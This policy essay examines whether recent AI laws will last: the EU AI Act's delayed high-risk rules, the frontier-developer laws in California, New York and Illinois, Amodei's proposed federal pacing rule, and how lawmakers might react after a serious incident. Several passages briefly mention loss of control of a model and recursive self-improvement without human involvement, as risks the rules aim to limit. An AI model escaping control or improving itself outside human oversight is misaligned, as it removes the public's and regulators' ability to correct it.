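A technical delay gives people time to finish something the law needs before it starts, while a delay that is a first step to repeal gives them time to renegotiate the law itself. The stated reason for a delay doesn't help much in telling which kind it is. New Zealand, for example, postponed its internet disconnection rule so that providers could finish a code of practice, then dropped the rule when the code failed.

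One earlier EU delay was followed by cuts to the law, and another by a second delay. In April 2025 the EU postponed sustainability reporting for thousands of companies, and by the end of that year its institutions had agreed to exempt most of them. It postponed its law against products linked to deforestation in December 2024, and again a year later.

Progress on the standards will be the earliest evidence of whether the AI Act will be postponed again. Companies need months to apply a standard, so if those on risk management, data and accuracy are not published by the summer of 2027, the argument that succeeded in 2026 could be used again. The Commission must publish guidance for makers of regulated products by August 1, 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by September 2. Member states also need working authorities, and if many more than eight have them, that would suggest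 that governments expect to enforce the rules.

The Commission must also decide by August 2, 2027 which high-risk duties it can limit because other product laws already give equal protection. It will do this through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Broad delegated acts could go beyond removing duplication and reduce the AI Act's requirements without a new vote on it.

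A new bill would be the clearest sign of further change. If it changed only the dates, it would be a second postponement, but if it removed uses from the high-risk list or dropped the duty to show compliance before sale, it would look much more like Colorado's replacement. At the pace of the 2026 amendment, the Commission would have to propose a bill by late March 2027 for it to take effect before December 2. But the EU passed the 2025 delay to sustainability reporting in about seven weeks, so the lack of a proposal by then would not rule out another last-minute change.

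Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, plans to continue a "regulatory deep cleaning" of EU digital law, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published in November 2026. That could mean more cuts to the AI Act or none. So far, the 2026 amendment looks closer to a technical delay than a reversal, because the standards were late and Parliament and the Council refused some of the proposed cuts. If the December 2027 date is missed, the cause is more likely to be a second postponement than repeal.

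## How secure the laws on frontier AI developers are

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models on schedule, and three American states have passed laws covering many of the same companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. None of the three has been repealed, but New York rewrote its law 98 days after the governor signed it.

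### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place most duties only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California also counts the computing used to fine-tune a model toward the threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

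Under California's SB 53, a company with $2 billion in revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk before it releases a model in the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With the model, the company must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and any outside involvement. It can include this report in the "system card" that developers already publish with new models (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

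If the company loses control of the model and someone is hurt, it must tell that office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. It also breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
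|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; new version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
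| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | Attorney general |

The audit is the main new requirement in Illinois. Neither of the other two states requires one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also bars its cities from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

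### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul asked for a weaker law (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed the original in December, on condition that legislators pass the amendments she had negotiated. In her signing memorandum, she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*).

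The amending act repeals and replaces the whole article that the first act added. The Senate passed the amending act 58–1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
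| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office that can write rules |
| Cost of supervision | Paid by the state | Fees on large developers |

The most important provision removed from New York's act was the ban on releasing a dangerous model, which was the act's only direct limit on what a developer could do. Legislators had already dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. But the state gained a permanent office that can write rules, which neither California nor Illinois has.

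In terms of what companies had to do, New York repealed and replaced its law in a little over three months, much faster than Colorado. But Hochul had settled the changes before she signed the bill, which she could have vetoed instead, so the rewrite was closer to a last round of drafting than to a change of mind. Companies in New York knew the main terms from the day she signed, while those in Colorado spent two years not knowing which duties would remain.

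### Why California settled for less

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, later, to undergo a yearly outside audit. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

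Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 leaves that objection unresolved, because it keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue test for most duties. In the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature concedes that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

SB 53 differs from the vetoed SB 1047 in the duties it imposes. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Their report emphasized transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill still lost some support because of the new duties. The Senate had passed an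 early version 37–0 before Wiener added them, and the final vote was 29–8.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Both companies supported New York's RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while calling for a federal law, according to Ha. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a campaign fund that set out to defeat Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the Assembly.

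Narrowing SB 53 got it signed and probably also made it more stable, since companies that already publish safety frameworks gain little from a repeal. That claim is untested, because California never had a broader law in effect for comparison, and the Massachusetts software tax showed that a law passed by large majorities can still be repealed. Timing also helped SB 53. The legislature was out of session for the whole three months between the signing and the effective date, so it could not amend or delay the law in the period when laws seem most vulnerable.

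Since then, much of the pressure to change the template has come from people who want stricter rules. An Illinois bill includes the yearly audit that California had dropped, and the state Senate passed it 52–5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026).

### Where a reversal could come from

Congress is the most likely source of a reversal. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state duties cover nearly everything these laws do, and its sponsors are revising the bill for the new Congress. Preemption is therefore the only route to reversal whose trigger is clearly present for all three states. But a federal law along those lines would keep most of the duties, so companies would have little compliance work to undo. State attorneys general would lose out, as would the public if federal officials were less willing to enforce the law.

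The main danger to the Illinois audits is postponement. Auditors need an agreed standard to check a company against, and none exists yet for catastrophic risk. The lack of standards was the EU's best reason for delaying its high-risk rules. Illinois legislators have a full session in spring 2027 before the audits begin, and they could easily defend a delay if there are still few qualified auditors by then. New York's law takes effect on January 1, before the regular session opens, so delaying it would require a special session this month.

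A lawsuit against these laws is plausible at any time. xAI, itself a frontier developer, has already sued over other AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota, and the Justice Department has a task force to bring such cases. A company would probably argue compelled speech, which threatens the requirements for risk assessments more than those for incident reports. Because the laws share a template, a ruling against one would help challengers argue against the others, although a federal appeals court's decision on California's law would not bind courts in New York or Illinois. New York limited its act to models developed or operated in the state, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). This makes it harder to claim that New York is regulating the whole country.

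These laws could be weakened through non-enforcement, which would be the hardest route to notice. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, so enforcement depends on one official's priorities in each state. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. The group could publicize its complaint but could not sue under SB 53. New York's law is better protected because, according to BillTrack50's summary, it has two enforcers and developers pay for the new office.

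Outright repeal has no visible trigger. Democrats control all three legislatures, and no large group of voters or businesses is asking for it.

### Cheap to keep

The laws cover very few companies, so they avoid the broad opposition that Colorado's act met from employers, lenders and landlords. Each covered company can afford a long lawsuit, but suing could damage its public reputation for safety. The duties are close to what the leading developers already did voluntarily, and a company that would publish a safety framework anyway may like a law that makes its rivals do the same.

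The same features make these laws less valuable to the public. A developer could weaken its own framework, publish the change, and still comply with the law. SB 53 could then stay in force for decades while requiring less each year, and a count of repeals would not capture that decline.

Few people would notice if developers stopped filing incident reports, and the groups that would fight for the laws are small. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The bill passed, but its sponsors have nothing like the membership that saved the Affordable Care Act from repeal. Developers' employees may become a stronger constituency, since California and Illinois protect those who report dangers.

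The thresholds will also become outdated, and they could end up covering too many developers or too few. When a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that its computing threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The states' revenue test prevents most of that. But it would also exempt a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales from most of the duties, however capable its models.

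California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. A New York bill would go further by having the new office review its regulations annually in light of incidents and technical advances, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Revising a rule is easier than passing a new law, which helps when a threshold needs raising, but annual reviews also give lobbyists a yearly chance to narrow the rule.

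### Amodei's proposal

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law that would go well beyond these disclosure duties. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

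The last two principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), one way would be to make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Another provision would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

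This wait is not a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version of the wait on itself and delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to do more in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on that in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

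Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The objection is serious for mandatory testing, which costs about the same whether a model earns a billion dollars or nothing. Lawmakers could answer much of it with a revenue threshold like those in state laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the plan came from Anthropic, which was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection counts most against self-regulation, which Amodei also says nobody should trust as a complete solution.

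Others doubt that Anthropic would back a strong version when it mattered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the company's leaked October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. The November outline is tougher, but it doesn't commit anyone to specific legislative text.

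Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a related scheme in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on loose judgment under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on with official approval. This objection applies fully to Amodei's plan. Westover's other objection, that rules on deployment act too late, applies less because Amodei's plan would also let the government stop training.

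### What a wait would cost

The cost of the waiting period depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose a company's old model lets it do research at *a* times the speed of unaided staff, and the new one at *b* times. During a wait of *W* days it goes on using the old model, so it falls behind by

W × (1 − a/b) days,

measured at the new, faster speed. As an invented example, take a 90-day wait. If the old model speeds up research 1.5 times and the new one 2 times, the company loses about 23 days. If the new one speeds it up 5 times, the company loses 63 days, and the loss approaches the full 90 as the gap between the models widens.

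The rule would burden companies little while AI contributed little to AI research, and much more once AI did most of the work, which is when Amodei thinks the rule is needed. Companies could sincerely agree to it today and fight it two years later. The burden would return with every much stronger model, so their executives could calculate it each time.

A waiting period that binds every American company equally does not change their ranking much, so the main concern is competitors the law does not cover, above all those in China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good answer while Chinese developers are behind. If one of them released a model clearly ahead of the American ones, people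 would blame the waiting period whether or not it was responsible.

Congress would still find it hard to repeal the rule, for the usual reasons, but an administration could weaken it more easily. Officials who disliked the rule could set the bar for "significantly greater capabilities" so high that no model met it, much as Germany's interior ministry did with its blocking law. Companies could also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them significant alone. A power to block training would be even easier to neutralize, since officials could simply not use it. Writing a numerical test into the statute would close some of these gaps, but it would add another threshold that becomes outdated.

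The rule would need defenders who notice when it weakens. These could include the embedded evaluators, if the law let them report publicly, and the more than 1,000 AI company employees who signed the July letter asking for tools to pace development. The pause on funding risky virus research had no such group defending it.

### After a serious incident

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, predicts that if politicians decide AI is moving too fast and nobody has prepared a workable way to slow it, they will use blunt methods, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. He expects misuse or loss of control to be among the things that could frighten them into doing so. On this view, politicians would discard modest rules after an incident, and the way to avoid a crackdown is to draft better rules beforehand.

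The history of American drug law supports part of this. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The 1906 law then in force let the government act against false labels but did not require anyone to test a drug for safety. The next year Congress replaced it with an act that required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and that act is still the basis of American drug regulation. The disaster led to the end of the old law but made drug regulation more secure. Reformers had been trying to pass a new law for several years, so a draft was ready.

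Like the 1906 law, SB 53 and its counterparts mainly govern what companies say. What happened to these laws after a disaster would depend on what went wrong. If a company had broken its published framework, a prosecutor could use the existing law, and legislators might only raise the penalties. If the company had followed its framework and reported on time, the incident would show that disclosure had not been enough, and the case for replacing these laws with powers to test and block models would be very strong. If the model came from a small or foreign developer, legislators would probably start by changing which developers the laws cover.

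A rule passed in alarm could also be a poor one. Like a wartime law, an emergency shutdown of AI laboratories would be at risk of reversal once the alarm passed, because its costs would keep growing while memory of the incident faded. A licensing system with staff, procedures and approved products has a better chance of lasting. Drug companies constantly fight individual decisions of the Food and Drug Administration, but those with drugs on the market benefit from its approval, and few would want to abolish it.
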